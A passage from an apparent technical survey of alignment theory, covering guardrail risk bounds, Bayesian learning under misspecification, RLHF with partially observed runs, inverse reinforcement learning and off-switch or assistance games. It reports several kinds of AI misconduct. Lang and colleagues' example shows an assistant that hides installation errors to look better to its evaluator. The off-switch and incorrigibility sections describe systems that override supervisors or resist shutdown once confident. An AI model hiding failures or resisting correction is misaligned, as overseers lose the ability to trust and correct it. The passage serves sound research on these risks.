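The theorem's guarantee is also useful here only when $\alpha$ is very small. The true list has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so the theorem ensures that the guardrail's estimate is at least the true risk with probability $1-1024\alpha$. For that probability to be 95%, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.00005, and above 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. In another 10,000 episodes, with arms picked at random and no explosions, the estimate at larger $\alpha$ was high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees,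 but mostly for fairly safe actions. When an action's true probability of harm was 50%, a guardrail with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated it.

The paper ends with six open problems. One is overcaution, which the paper suggests a human mentor could reduce by demonstrating harmless behaviour. Two more are computing the posterior and searching for a cautious hypothesis each time the agent wants to act, which are both hard because a realistic set of hypotheses is enormous. The paper proposes training neural networks to approximate both. A complete theory of the evidence may be too large to handle, so the bounds would have to work with partial explanations. Developers would also need a way to turn a safety rule written in ordinary language into a harm variable. A neural network's risk estimates will contain errors, and the agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit them.

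### A predictor trained towards the posterior

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network, the Scientist AI predictor, that would supply such probabilities for questions in ordinary language. A preparation step first labels the training data to separate claims from facts. For example, a web page arguing that the Earth is flat becomes a record that a certain society made that argument in a certain year. Only measurements, proofs and the outputs of computations are labeled as facts.

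The predictor $Q$ learns to give the probability of one statement given another. Its target is $P_n$, the posterior from a fixed prior and $n$ records. The training signal must not depend on the effects of people using the predictor's answers, so that training does not directly favour a predictor that steers events.

The paper's accuracy claims involve two limits. With more computation, $Q$ approaches $P_n$. With more data, $P_n$ approaches a limit of its own, $P_\infty$.

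For the computation limit, the paper requires a training objective whose only minimum is $P_n$. This doesn't ensure that training will reach the minimum, so the paper also assumes that the share of deployed queries on which $Q$ is off by more than a margin $\delta_t$ goes to zero, and that the margin itself goes to zero as training continues. From this, the paper proves that confident mistakes become rare. For example, the share of queries on which $Q$ exceeds 95% while $P_n$ is below 90% goes to zero, because every such query has a gap of more than five percentage points and $\delta_t$ eventually drops below that. The proof is correct, but the result follows almost directly from the assumption. As the paper acknowledges, a predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on some rare queries.

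The data limit requires conditions like those of the countable theorem. At least one causal model that the system considers must be exactly right and have positive prior probability. The records must also become as informative about the causal model as all observable facts together would be. The result then covers statements whose truth someone could deduce from the observed data, but not unobservable matters such as people's intentions, about which $P_\infty$ may remain uncertain forever. The paper also assumes that the best explanations of the data will involve facts about the world as well as who said what, and that the network will understand statements as people intend them. It supports these two assumptions only with informal arguments.

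With limited data, $P_n$ can be wrong even if $Q$ matches it perfectly. Suppose a hazard has prior odds of 1:1000 and evidence about it appears in one record in a million. After 100,000 records, $P_n$ most likely still gives the hazard a probability of about 0.1%, and a perfectly honest predictor outputs that figure whether or not the hazard is real. The paper defines honesty as faithfulness to $P_n$ and leaves open whether $P_n$ reflects the relevant dangers.

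An imperfectly trained predictor can still bound the probability of harm if the size of its errors is known. If $Q$ is within one percentage point of $P_n$ and gives a harm probability of 3%, then the probability under $P_n$ is at most 4%. But the paper offers no way to calculate this margin for a real network, because that would require comparing the network with a posterior that nobody can compute. It recommends conservative thresholds and abstaining when uncertainty is large.

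The paper's main theorem bounds the chance that training has produced a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, deploying it would raise the log odds of a specified harm by more than an allowed amount, as judged by $P_n$. The theorem groups all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network has its random starting weights, and let $C_{\text{bad}}$ be the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. At every step of training, the chance of a dangerous predictor is then at most $C_{\text{bad}}\times R$. This follows because the dangerous share of each band is at most $C_{\text{bad}}\times R$, so the share across all bands is too.

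If $R$ is one in a million and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 1,000, the chance is at most 0.1%. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a million, the theorem guarantees nothing. The guarantee therefore depends on two numbers that the paper can't calculate. The paper argues that $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because training has no signal that points towards dangerous predictors, and that $R$ should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In its example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users over 100 critical turns each, and the predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns as safe. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. The paper offers this only as an illustration, since its theorem doesn't assume independence.

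Independence is the weak point, because one fault can produce all 10,000 errors. The guardrail compares the estimated odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds it. A predictor that hasn't yet learned to take the released answer into account gives the same estimate both times, so the difference is always zero and the guardrail never blocks anything. A half-trained network could plausibly be in this state without having any hidden goal. The paper requires training to give weight to questions about harm, so the fault would raise the predictor's loss. But other predictors with the same loss may share the fault, in which case $R$ isn't tiny. According to an appendix, the argument for rarity weakens if dangerous errors lie along directions that the training loss barely penalises.

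The theorem also measures danger by $P_n$ and doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. Even with a perfect predictor, the paper needs a separate assumption that individually acceptable answers don't add up to something harmful. If each of 10,000 answers raised the log odds of a disaster by 0.001 and the increases added up, a one-in-a-million risk would rise to about 2%.

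A simpler result in the paper doesn't depend on the claim about $C_{\text{bad}}$. If a guardrail using $P_n$ itself would be safe, the system is safe in the limit of unlimited training. The result gives no guarantee for an imperfectly trained predictor. For the main theorem, Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether $R$ is small by searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss. Finding many would refute that claim, but it could still be false if the search found none.

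## Converging on the wrong answer

Theorems showing that Bayesian learners converge on the truth assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right. Models of human judgement almost never meet that condition. When every hypothesis is false, the learner usually still becomes certain of one of them.

### The closest false hypothesis

If the observations come from a distribution $g$ that matches neither of two hypotheses $h_1$ and $h_2$, each one changes the log odds of $h_1$ against $h_2$ by an average of

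$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,h_2)-\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,h_1).$$

The hypothesis with the smaller KL divergence from $g$ therefore gains at a steady rate, and the odds in its favour grow exponentially.

Suppose an AI system passes 90% of its audits, but its supervisor considers only two pass rates, 80% and 99%. The 99% figure is one percentage point closer to the truth, but 100 audits with 90 passes turn even odds into 48,000:1 in favour of 80%. Each failure multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by 20, and the ten failures outweigh the 90 passes.

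*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) traces this result to a 1966 paper by Robert Berk. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended it to models with infinitely many parameters and gave a rate of convergence. The proof requires the prior to give enough probability to hypotheses near the closest one and limits how complex the set of hypotheses can be.

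A false model can still give a useful answer. Kleijn and van der Vaart showed that someone who fits a curve assuming normally distributed errors can recover the correct curve even when the errors have another distribution. But in the example of three camps of raters with cyclic preferences, a Bradley–Terry learner given 10,000 comparisons of each pair estimates that 50% prefer A to B, with a 95% interval of less than one percentage point either way. The true share is 67%. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) proves a limit theorem that covers such fits, because the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is concave in the scores.

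Jewson contrasts a false model with a badly chosen prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate. More data generally doesn't reduce the effect of a false model.

The width of the posterior can be wrong even when its centre is right. If each rater gives ten identical labels and the learner treats them all as independent, then with 3,745 labels the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.8 percentage points, but the estimate varies by about 2.6 points from sample to sample. A 95% interval then contains the true share only 46% of the time. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) shows that, for a broad class of models, the posterior can also be too wide. If a developer recruits exactly half the raters from a group in which 90% prefer A and half from a group in which 10% do, the usual interval for the overall share is 1.7 times as wide as it needs to be.

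### Beliefs that never reach the best model

Positive prior probability near the closest hypothesis doesn't guarantee convergence to it. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples that show why further assumptions are necessary. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows convergence failing in an ordinary curve-fitting problem.

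Each data point began with a coin flip. On heads, the computer drew $x$ at random between −1 and 1 and set $y$ to random noise around zero. On tails, it set both to exactly zero. The learner considered polynomial curves of increasing degree and assumed the noise was equally large everywhere. The best available hypothesis was the simplest one, a flat line at zero, and the prior gave flat lines substantial probability.

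As the sample grew, the posterior moved towards increasingly complicated curves, which predicted $y$ badly. The points at exactly zero caused this, although they lay on the correct line. No single hypothesis allowed for small noise at $x=0$ and large noise elsewhere, but a mixture of wiggly curves that agree near zero and disagree elsewhere imitates that pattern. The mixture gave the observed data a higher probability than the flat line did, so Bayes' rule favoured the curves in it, even though each described the data worse than the flat line did.

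When Grünwald and van Ommen used a single model with many parameters instead, the learner eventually recovered, but it needed far more data than with a correct model. These results come from simulations, and the paper leaves open how often real data behave this way. An earlier proof by Grünwald and Langford covers a more artificial problem.

The proposed repair raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule. A value below 1 makes each observation count for less. Grünwald and van Ommen's method chooses $\eta$ from the data, and with $\eta$ near 0.4 it performed well on the coin-flip problem. In the example of ten identical labels per rater, $\eta=0.1$ would give exactly the right width. But for a fixed set of hypotheses, a lower learning rate doesn't change which one is closest to the data, so a learner converging on the wrong answer still reaches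 it, only more slowly.

### 3,745 votes for the worse answer

Suppose 52% of raters prefer the worse of two answers, perhaps because it agrees with their own opinions. Training on these ratings rewards sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Collecting more labels then makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. By Hoeffding's bound, the better answer has at most a 5% chance of winning a vote of 3,745 independent labels.

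A Bayesian learner that assumes 52% of raters prefer the better answer makes the same mistake, because each label now adds an average of 0.0032 nats of evidence for the wrong ranking. The odds below start from even prior odds.

| Labels | Chance that the better answer wins the vote | Typical odds for the wrong ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 1.08:1 |
| 101 | 34% | 1.4:1 |
| 1,001 | 10% | 25:1 |
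| 3,745 | 0.7% | 160,000:1 |

A developer who asks one rater is much more likely to get the right answer than one who asks 3,745.

Random errors, such as misclicks, average out because they are as likely to favour one answer as the other. If 10% of raters clicked at random, the signal would be weaker, but more labels would still recover it. A systematic error pushes every label's expected value in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it.

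An estimate can converge on the wrong answer even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a product's users are split equally between two groups, and 60% of the first group and 36% of the second prefer answer A, so 48% of all users prefer A. If 70% of the recruited raters come from the first group, the share of votes for A converges to 52.8%, and the developer concludes that most users prefer A. Reweighting the votes fixes this if the developer knows which groups matter and how large they are, and if the recruited members of each group resemble the rest of that group.

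The choice of answers to show raters can also cause systematic error. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, separate RLHF's error into parts that behave differently as training grows. The sampling error shrinks with more prompts and more answers per prompt. The reward shift error comes from using a reward model on answers unlike those it learned from, and it is at most

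$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\times\text{(root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution)},$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the language model's answers have moved from that distribution. A further error, from limiting extreme values when estimating the KL penalty, also persists however many samples the developer draws.

Suppose the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 1% of its training answers were very long. If the language model now gives very long answers half the time, the multiplier is about 5 and the bound is about 0.5. The error can be that large if the reward model overrates every very long answer by 1 and is right about all others, because its root-mean-square error is then 0.1 on its training answers and its average error is 0.5 in use. Training the language model will tend to cause such a shift, because it favours whatever the reward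 model overrates.

### What raters don't see

Even careful, representative raters can teach a system the wrong lesson if they see only part of its work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an evaluator who compares pairs of runs but sees only part of each, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about the rest and prefers the run with the higher expected reward under that belief, with Boltzmann noise. The learning procedure wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw everything.

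Lang and colleagues proved that if each state always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects the policy that looks best to the evaluator. In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver, for a reward of 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics chips. The CUDA installation works half the time, and the reward is 10 for success and −5 for failure. The assistant can also suppress error messages, which hides a failure from the log and lowers its reward to −6. If only the driver appears in the log, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped there or hid a failure.

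| After installing the driver, the assistant | True expected reward | Expected reward as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| installs CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| installs CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to believe a hidden failure is more than 83% likely whenever the log mentions only the driver.

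Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation, in which a policy looks better because it makes the evaluator overestimate its reward by more than the best policy would. They also define overjustification, in which a policy gives up real reward so that the evaluator underestimates its reward less.

In their example of overjustification, an assistant installs Python, for a reward of 1, and then tries to install NumPy. Success is worth 5 and failure −1. The log always shows a failure, but it shows a success only if the assistant turns on detailed logging. Suppose the installation works half the time, logging a success in detail adds clutter that reduces the reward by 1, and an evaluator who sees only the Python message thinks there is a 10% chance that NumPy was installed silently. Installing quietly is truly worth 3 but looks like 0.75 to the evaluator, who usually assumes that nothing happened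 after the Python installation. Detailed logging both is worth and appears to be worth 2.5, so RLHF selects it.

At least one of these two failures must occur whenever the policy that RLHF selects isn't optimal under the true reward and the optimal policy doesn't maximise the apparent reward. For any policy, the apparent reward equals the true reward plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The selected policy has a higher apparent reward and a lower true reward than the optimal policy, so it must have a larger average overestimate, which is deceptive inflation, or a smaller average underestimate, which is overjustification. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

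The theorem doesn't show how often this happens with real language models. Lang and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Denison and colleagues in which deceptive behaviour emerged when evaluators had a partial view or little time.

A developer could instead give the learning procedure a correct model of what the evaluator sees and believes. Unlimited comparisons then determine the total reward of every run, up to a constant and any changes that don't affect the evaluator's choices. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the comparisons determine only that their rewards average 10. Rewards of 0 without suppression and 20 with it would fit every comparison, and an assistant trained on them would suppress errors. In the NumPy example,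 this ambiguity doesn't arise, so the comparisons determine the total reward up to a constant.

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four variants of these examples with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the version that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. That version failed in one of the two CUDA variants because of the remaining ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the other to luck. In these tests, the procedure had access to the evaluator's exact choice probabilities and beliefs, which no developer would have.

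### Small errors in the model of the demonstrator

In inverse reinforcement learning, a nearly correct model of the demonstrator can still produce a badly wrong reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error with a distance between reward functions that is unaffected by potential shaping, redistribution over next states and positive scaling. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart.

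They proved that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's, no guarantee of an error below 0.5 is possible for any of the standard models. Suppose the person discounts by 0.95 per step and the observer assumes 0.94. A reward function that gives 283 for entering a room and −300 for leaving it one step later makes the detour worth 1 at the assumed discount factor, so to the observer it fits a person who mildly likes the detour. At the person's real discount factor, the same reward function makes the detour worth −2. If the two factors were closer, larger rewards and penalties would have the same effect.

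A wrong model of the environment's transitions has a similar effect. Skalse and Abate describe a person on a slippery grid, where a step to the right leads straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. Suppose the person gets a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving right along either diagonal, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Stepping right gives an average reward of 1, so the person keeps doing it. An observer who thinks steps always go straight would infer a reward of 1 for moving straight right, when the true reward is −1.

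Small errors in the observed behaviour also matter. With $\beta=1$, a person who values tea 0.01 more than coffee chooses it 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. Skalse and Abate regard this as a minor problem by itself, since such weak preferences are unlikely. But requiring rewards to have a certain size doesn't remove the problem, because potential shaping can make a reward larger without affecting behaviour.

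A wrong value of $\beta$, by contrast, is harmless in their analysis because it only rescales the inferred reward. But the scale matters if a developer then subtracts a KL penalty of fixed weight from that reward.

These are worst-case results, so one bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. If every reward in the detour example had to lie between −1 and 1, a discount error of 0.01 would change the detour's value by at most 0.01. Over an unlimited number of steps, the same error could change a policy's value by up to 3.3, when the largest possible value is 20. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the negative results, provided the true reward meets the restriction. A developer has to justify that assumption on grounds other than the demonstrations.

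### Three ways to allow for bias

A richer model of the evaluator is the most direct remedy, and experiments by Chan and colleagues support it for demonstrations. For evaluators who see only part of what happens, Lang and colleagues proved that a slightly wrong model of their beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred total reward. This holds only when a perfect model would leave no ambiguity. The size of the error depends on how clearly the evaluator's choices distinguish between rewards. They also point out that beliefs differ between evaluators and that nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex environment.

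The rater's errors are hard to learn from data. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that the errors and the reward cannot be learned together from behaviour alone. Skalse and Abate report in their longer paper that Shah and colleagues tried to learn them in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties.

Combining several kinds of feedback helps if their biases differ. Suppose that ratings, demonstrations and expert reviews each favour the worse answer on 20% of questions, even with unlimited data. If these errors are independent, a majority of the three is wrong on 10.4% of questions. If all three favour the worse answer on the same questions, the majority is still wrong on 20%. That could easily happen if the experts and the raters see the same incomplete log. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgements based on partial views with a few expensive ones based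 on everything the system did. The expensive judgements would not depend on the incomplete log, but they require someone who can view and understand the whole run.

Explicit uncertainty about bias stops a learner from becoming too confident. Suppose it starts with even odds on whether answer A or answer B is better, and a 10% probability that raters lean towards the worse one. If the labels favour A by 52% to 48%, the learner's probability that A is better rises towards a limit of 90% as labels accumulate. If the raters are biased, the learner still gives the correct answer a probability of 10%, whereas a learner who trusted the raters would have put it at about one in 160,000 after 3,745 labels. This is an improvement, but the 10% is a guess, and more of these labels cannot correct it.

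The developer can improve on the guess by testing raters on questions whose better answer is already known. If the raters are biased by the same two percentage points there, it takes about 1,600 labels on average to move the odds from 9:1 in favour of reliable raters to 20:1 against. The developer still has to assume that raters behave the same way on questions with no known better answer. A rater who reliably picks the right capital city may prefer a flattering answer about their own business plan.

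## Deference that fades as a value learner becomes certain

A learner that has settled on the wrong answer does less harm if a person can still stop it. In models developed by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, an AI system that is unsure what people want gains by letting a person veto its actions. The gain shrinks as the system becomes surer, so this protection weakens as the learner converges.

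### A reward that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined what researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a prior over $\theta$ and updates it by watching the person. To act optimally, it needs only the current state and its posterior.

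In one example, the person makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta=0.52$, a person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that starts with a uniform prior and assumes the person simply did their best would then infer that $\theta$ is above 0.5, with a mean of 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.04, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does better by teaching the robot than by making the most valuable items themselves. Any robot that learns from people has to allow for such teaching, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that the robot's update after one action depends on the person's whole policy.

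### What a veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces shutdown to one decision by a robot. The robot can act immediately, bypassing the person, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot's action is worth +1 with probability $p$ and −1 otherwise. Acting at once is worth $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ on average. If the person always judges correctly, waiting for the person's decision is worth $p$, because the person allows every good action and blocks every bad one. Waiting is better than acting at once by $1-p$. If $p$ is below one half, the robot's best alternative to waiting is to switch itself off, and waiting is better than that by $p$. The advantage of waiting is never negative, but it vanishes as $p$ approaches 1.

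The same happens when the action can have any value. Suppose the robot's belief about that value is a normal distribution with mean 1. With a standard deviation of 1, waiting for a perfect judge is worth 0.083 more than acting. With a standard deviation of 0.5 it is worth 0.004 more, and with 0.25 about 0.000002 more. Reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.25 typically takes 16 times as much data.

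People also make mistakes. If the person misjudges the action with probability $e$, waiting is worth $p(1-e)-(1-p)e=p-e$, which beats acting only if $e$ is below $1-p$. With $e=5\%$:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot is sometimes right to override a person. Their example is a self-driving car that shouldn't let an unaccompanied toddler switch it off on the way to preschool. They also proved that a robot certain of its objective has no reason to defer to anyone less than perfectly rational.

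A designer could keep the robot permanently unsure, but in simulations the robot was most useful when its stated uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss in usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### Certain for the wrong reason

The robot bases its decision on its own $p$, which can approach 1 even when the action is bad. Take the raters who prefer the worse of two answers by 52% to 48%. Suppose the action replaces the better answer with the worse one, so its true value is −1, and the supervisor who holds the off switch errs 5% of the time. A Bayesian learner that trusts the raters waits for the supervisor at first. After about 920 labels, its odds in favour of acting typically pass 19:1 (95%), and it stops waiting. A veto after 3,745 labels would only divide the odds by 19, from about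 160,000:1 to 8,400:1.

Acting here loses 1, while waiting would have lost 0.05 on average. If the raters had been right and the action good, overriding the supervisor would have gained 0.05. The system therefore has to be right in more than 95% of the cases in which it overrides, and it can't establish that from the labels that made it confident. The supervisor protects against a learner that hasn't yet converged, but after convergence, safety depends on whether the learner converged on the truth.

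Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this loss of obedience in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, where a person repeatedly gives orders and the robot decides whether to follow each one. With a correct model, a robot that acts on its posterior mean does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. They also proved that if the robot's estimate of the person's preferences converges to the truth, the chance that it obeys converges to the chance that the order is optimal. For example, if a person gives the best order 70% of the time, the robot's chance of obeying approaches 70%. The proof assumes that the estimate eventually equals the true value exactly, which suits a finite list of possible preferences better than a continuous range.

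A robot's model of what people care about is rarely complete. In simulations with ten possible actions per round, Milli and colleagues removed some of the features that the person's preferences depended on. The robot then obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the model instead had irrelevant extra features, the robot obeyed more than necessary at first but still converged to the best possible performance. Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should err towards including too many features.

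Milli and colleagues also proposed a check for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and after each one it tests whether preferences fitted to that order alone would make it the best choice. If the robot's model is complete, they almost always should. If they fail to do so too often, the robot keeps obeying indefinitely. In the simulations, this check helped when features were missing and did no lasting harm when none were.

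*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that would pass this check and still fail. Its software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot repeatedly watches the person take the good action and predicts this perfectly, but takes the bad one whenever it acts itself. If the good action is shutting down, the robot ignores shutdown orders forever.

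Carey's main example is a programming error. A risky action is worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates $2+52\theta$, so it expects at least 2 from the risky action and takes it whatever the person says. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and $\theta=1$, the result is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does. Learning about $\theta$ makes things worse, because the faulty robot values the risky action at 28 while unsure and at 54 if it finds out that $\theta=1$.

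Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the faulty robot decides whether to obey it. Hard-coding obedience restores an average of 0.9, but only if the robot can't reach its goal by a route where the button doesn't work. Carey tried compensating the robot for being off. Large compensation made even robots without the fault shut themselves down, and compensation that left the robot indifferent failed as soon as avoiding the button brought a tiny benefit. He recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the program is wrong.

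### Fully updated deference

In *Problem of fully updated deference*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that uncertainty about values wouldn't make a capable system accept shutdown. His argument concerns an option that the off-switch game leaves out.

Suppose a system considers three utility functions equally likely, and the best outcome under each is worth 1 by that function and 0 by the other two. If people switched the system off, they would achieve 0.5 by the true function. Guessing which function is true has an expected value of only one third, so the system should accept shutdown rather than guess. But it could also resist shutdown, study people until it knew the true function, and then optimise that function, which is worth nearly 1. Because the system can foresee that it will learn the answer, it has a reason to resist now. Hadfield-Menell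 and colleagues had noted the same gap, writing that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn, and then decide.

Yudkowsky argues that this problem would remain even if the system believed that no observation could ever settle what the true value function is, because it would average over whatever uncertainty remained and then act like a system with a fixed goal. If it could never learn whether people want paperclips or staples, it might make half paperclips and half staples. And if it can learn nothing about the true function from people's behaviour, it has no reason to let people decide.

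Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, proved a related result for games in which each side sees only part of the situation. If the person knows nothing relevant that the AI doesn't, there is an optimal strategy in which the AI never waits. If the AI knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't, there is one in which it always waits. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, the AI may do best by sometimes acting without waiting, even if the person is perfectly rational. In their example, a person knows which version of an operating system is running, and the AI knows which version a file-deletion program was written for. If the AI always waits, the average payoff is 1. If it runs programs written for the old version at once and waits otherwise, the average payoff is 1.75, because the old program does little damage on the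 new system. Telling the person more can also make the AI wait less often.

The proof in *Human Control* (2023) that an assistance-game system will obey shutdown requests has similar limits. It requires, among other things, that the system knows what the person has observed and that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. Under those conditions, the system shuts down because it has already reached the same conclusion as the person.

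### What the prior has to include

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange on this argument between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of both Berkeley papers. Russell replied that the system should start from a weak prior that excludes no possible human values, then act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He said it could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior had given every other goal a probability of zero. If observing might itself do harm, the system should propose that too and wait for an answer. He added that a system whose final goal was slightly wrong, but still delivered 99.9% of the achievable value, would probably do far better than people on their own.

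Yudkowsky answered that a system stops investigating when more evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He also expects that any learning rule people can currently write down would settle on values far from human ones. According to the post, the disagreement is about whether the system could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct.

A weak prior over values can't prevent that by itself. In the rating example, the learner never ruled out that the original answer was better. It went wrong because it trusted the raters, so the prior also has to cover the ways people's behaviour can mislead. If the learner allows a 10% chance that the raters are biased, its confidence never exceeds 90%. Waiting for the supervisor is then worth 0.85 and acting is worth 0.80, so it waits. If it allowed only a 3% chance, its confidence would approach 97% and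 it would eventually override the supervisor. Russell's reply works in this example if the designer's allowance for bias is larger than the supervisor's error rate.

Deference also ends eventually if the learner can ask several supervisors. Starting from 9:1, two independent approvals raise the odds to about 3,200:1, and the learner no longer needs a third. That is harmless if the supervisors' errors are independent and rare. Russell's figure of 99.9% also depends on small errors in the model causing only small losses of value. Skalse and Abate's results show that this can fail in inverse reinforcement learning unless the possible rewards are restricted.

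Modeling the person as someone whose views change can also keep a system from becoming certain. If the person has changed their mind with probability $r$ since the system last checked, then even a system that knew their earlier view perfectly has $p=1-r$, and it waits if $r$ is larger than $e$. The assumption that people change their minds makes sense for a choice of restaurant but not for whether someone wants their files destroyed.

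### People who are still learning what they like

People may also not yet know what they want. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) with slot-machine arms whose average payouts nobody knows at first. In each round, the person suggests an arm, the robot chooses which one to pull, and only the person sees the payout. The pair is consistent if its average regret per round goes to zero.

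A robot can provably make the human-robot pair consistent if the person suggests the arm with the best record so far more often than any other arm. The robot explores every arm infinitely often, so the person's records become accurate, but it explores at an ever lower rate. The rest of the time it pulls the arm the person has suggested most.

Without the exploration, the pair can fail. Suppose one arm is known to pay 0.5, and an untried arm actually pays 1 with probability 80% and nothing otherwise. There is a 20% chance that the person gets nothing on their first try of the new arm. If they always pick the arm with the best record, they then return to the known arm. A robot that assumes people know what they like keeps pulling the known arm because the person keeps suggesting it. The pair loses an average of 0.3 per round forever, while the robot receives what looks like growing evidence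 for its mistaken belief.

A person who learns better alone isn't necessarily easier to help. Someone who repeats a choice after a win and switches at random after a loss keeps returning to bad arms when unassisted, and is never consistent. But each suggestion this person makes reveals whether the last pull won, so a robot can infer every reward and match the best possible bandit strategy. Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people, four arms and 50 rounds. With assistance, this strategy had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. Across strategies, the more a person's first five choices revealed about the best arm, the lower the assisted regret (a correlation of −0.82).

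The robot's model of the person mattered a great deal. The table shows how much total reward changed with assistance over the 50 rounds.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot trained for this kind of person | Robot assumes the person already knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the arm with the best record, sometimes at random | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
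| Nearly optimal learner | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Even when the model was right, the nearly optimal learner ended up slightly worse off, which Chan and colleagues attribute to their approximate training method. They didn't test real people, and no designer knows exactly how real people learn.

In another version, the robot chose each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person pull one. The trained robot first tried the arms evenly so that the person could learn, then let the person choose and watched, and finally took over for the remaining rounds. This is the pattern Yudkowsky described, and it was the best strategy here because the robot's model of the person was right.

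### Assistance games in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only tiny assistance games, with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (*AssistanceZero*, 2025) trained an assistant to help a person build houses in a Minecraft-like world with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Only the person sees the blueprint. Each block correctly placed or broken adds 1 to their shared reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1.

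Assistants trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm mostly learned to do nothing, and built at most 7% of the house even after several adjustments. Laidlaw and colleagues think the rewards were so noisy that early in training the assistants mainly learned that building usually goes wrong. The assistants' inactivity came from poor optimisation, though it looks like caution from outside.

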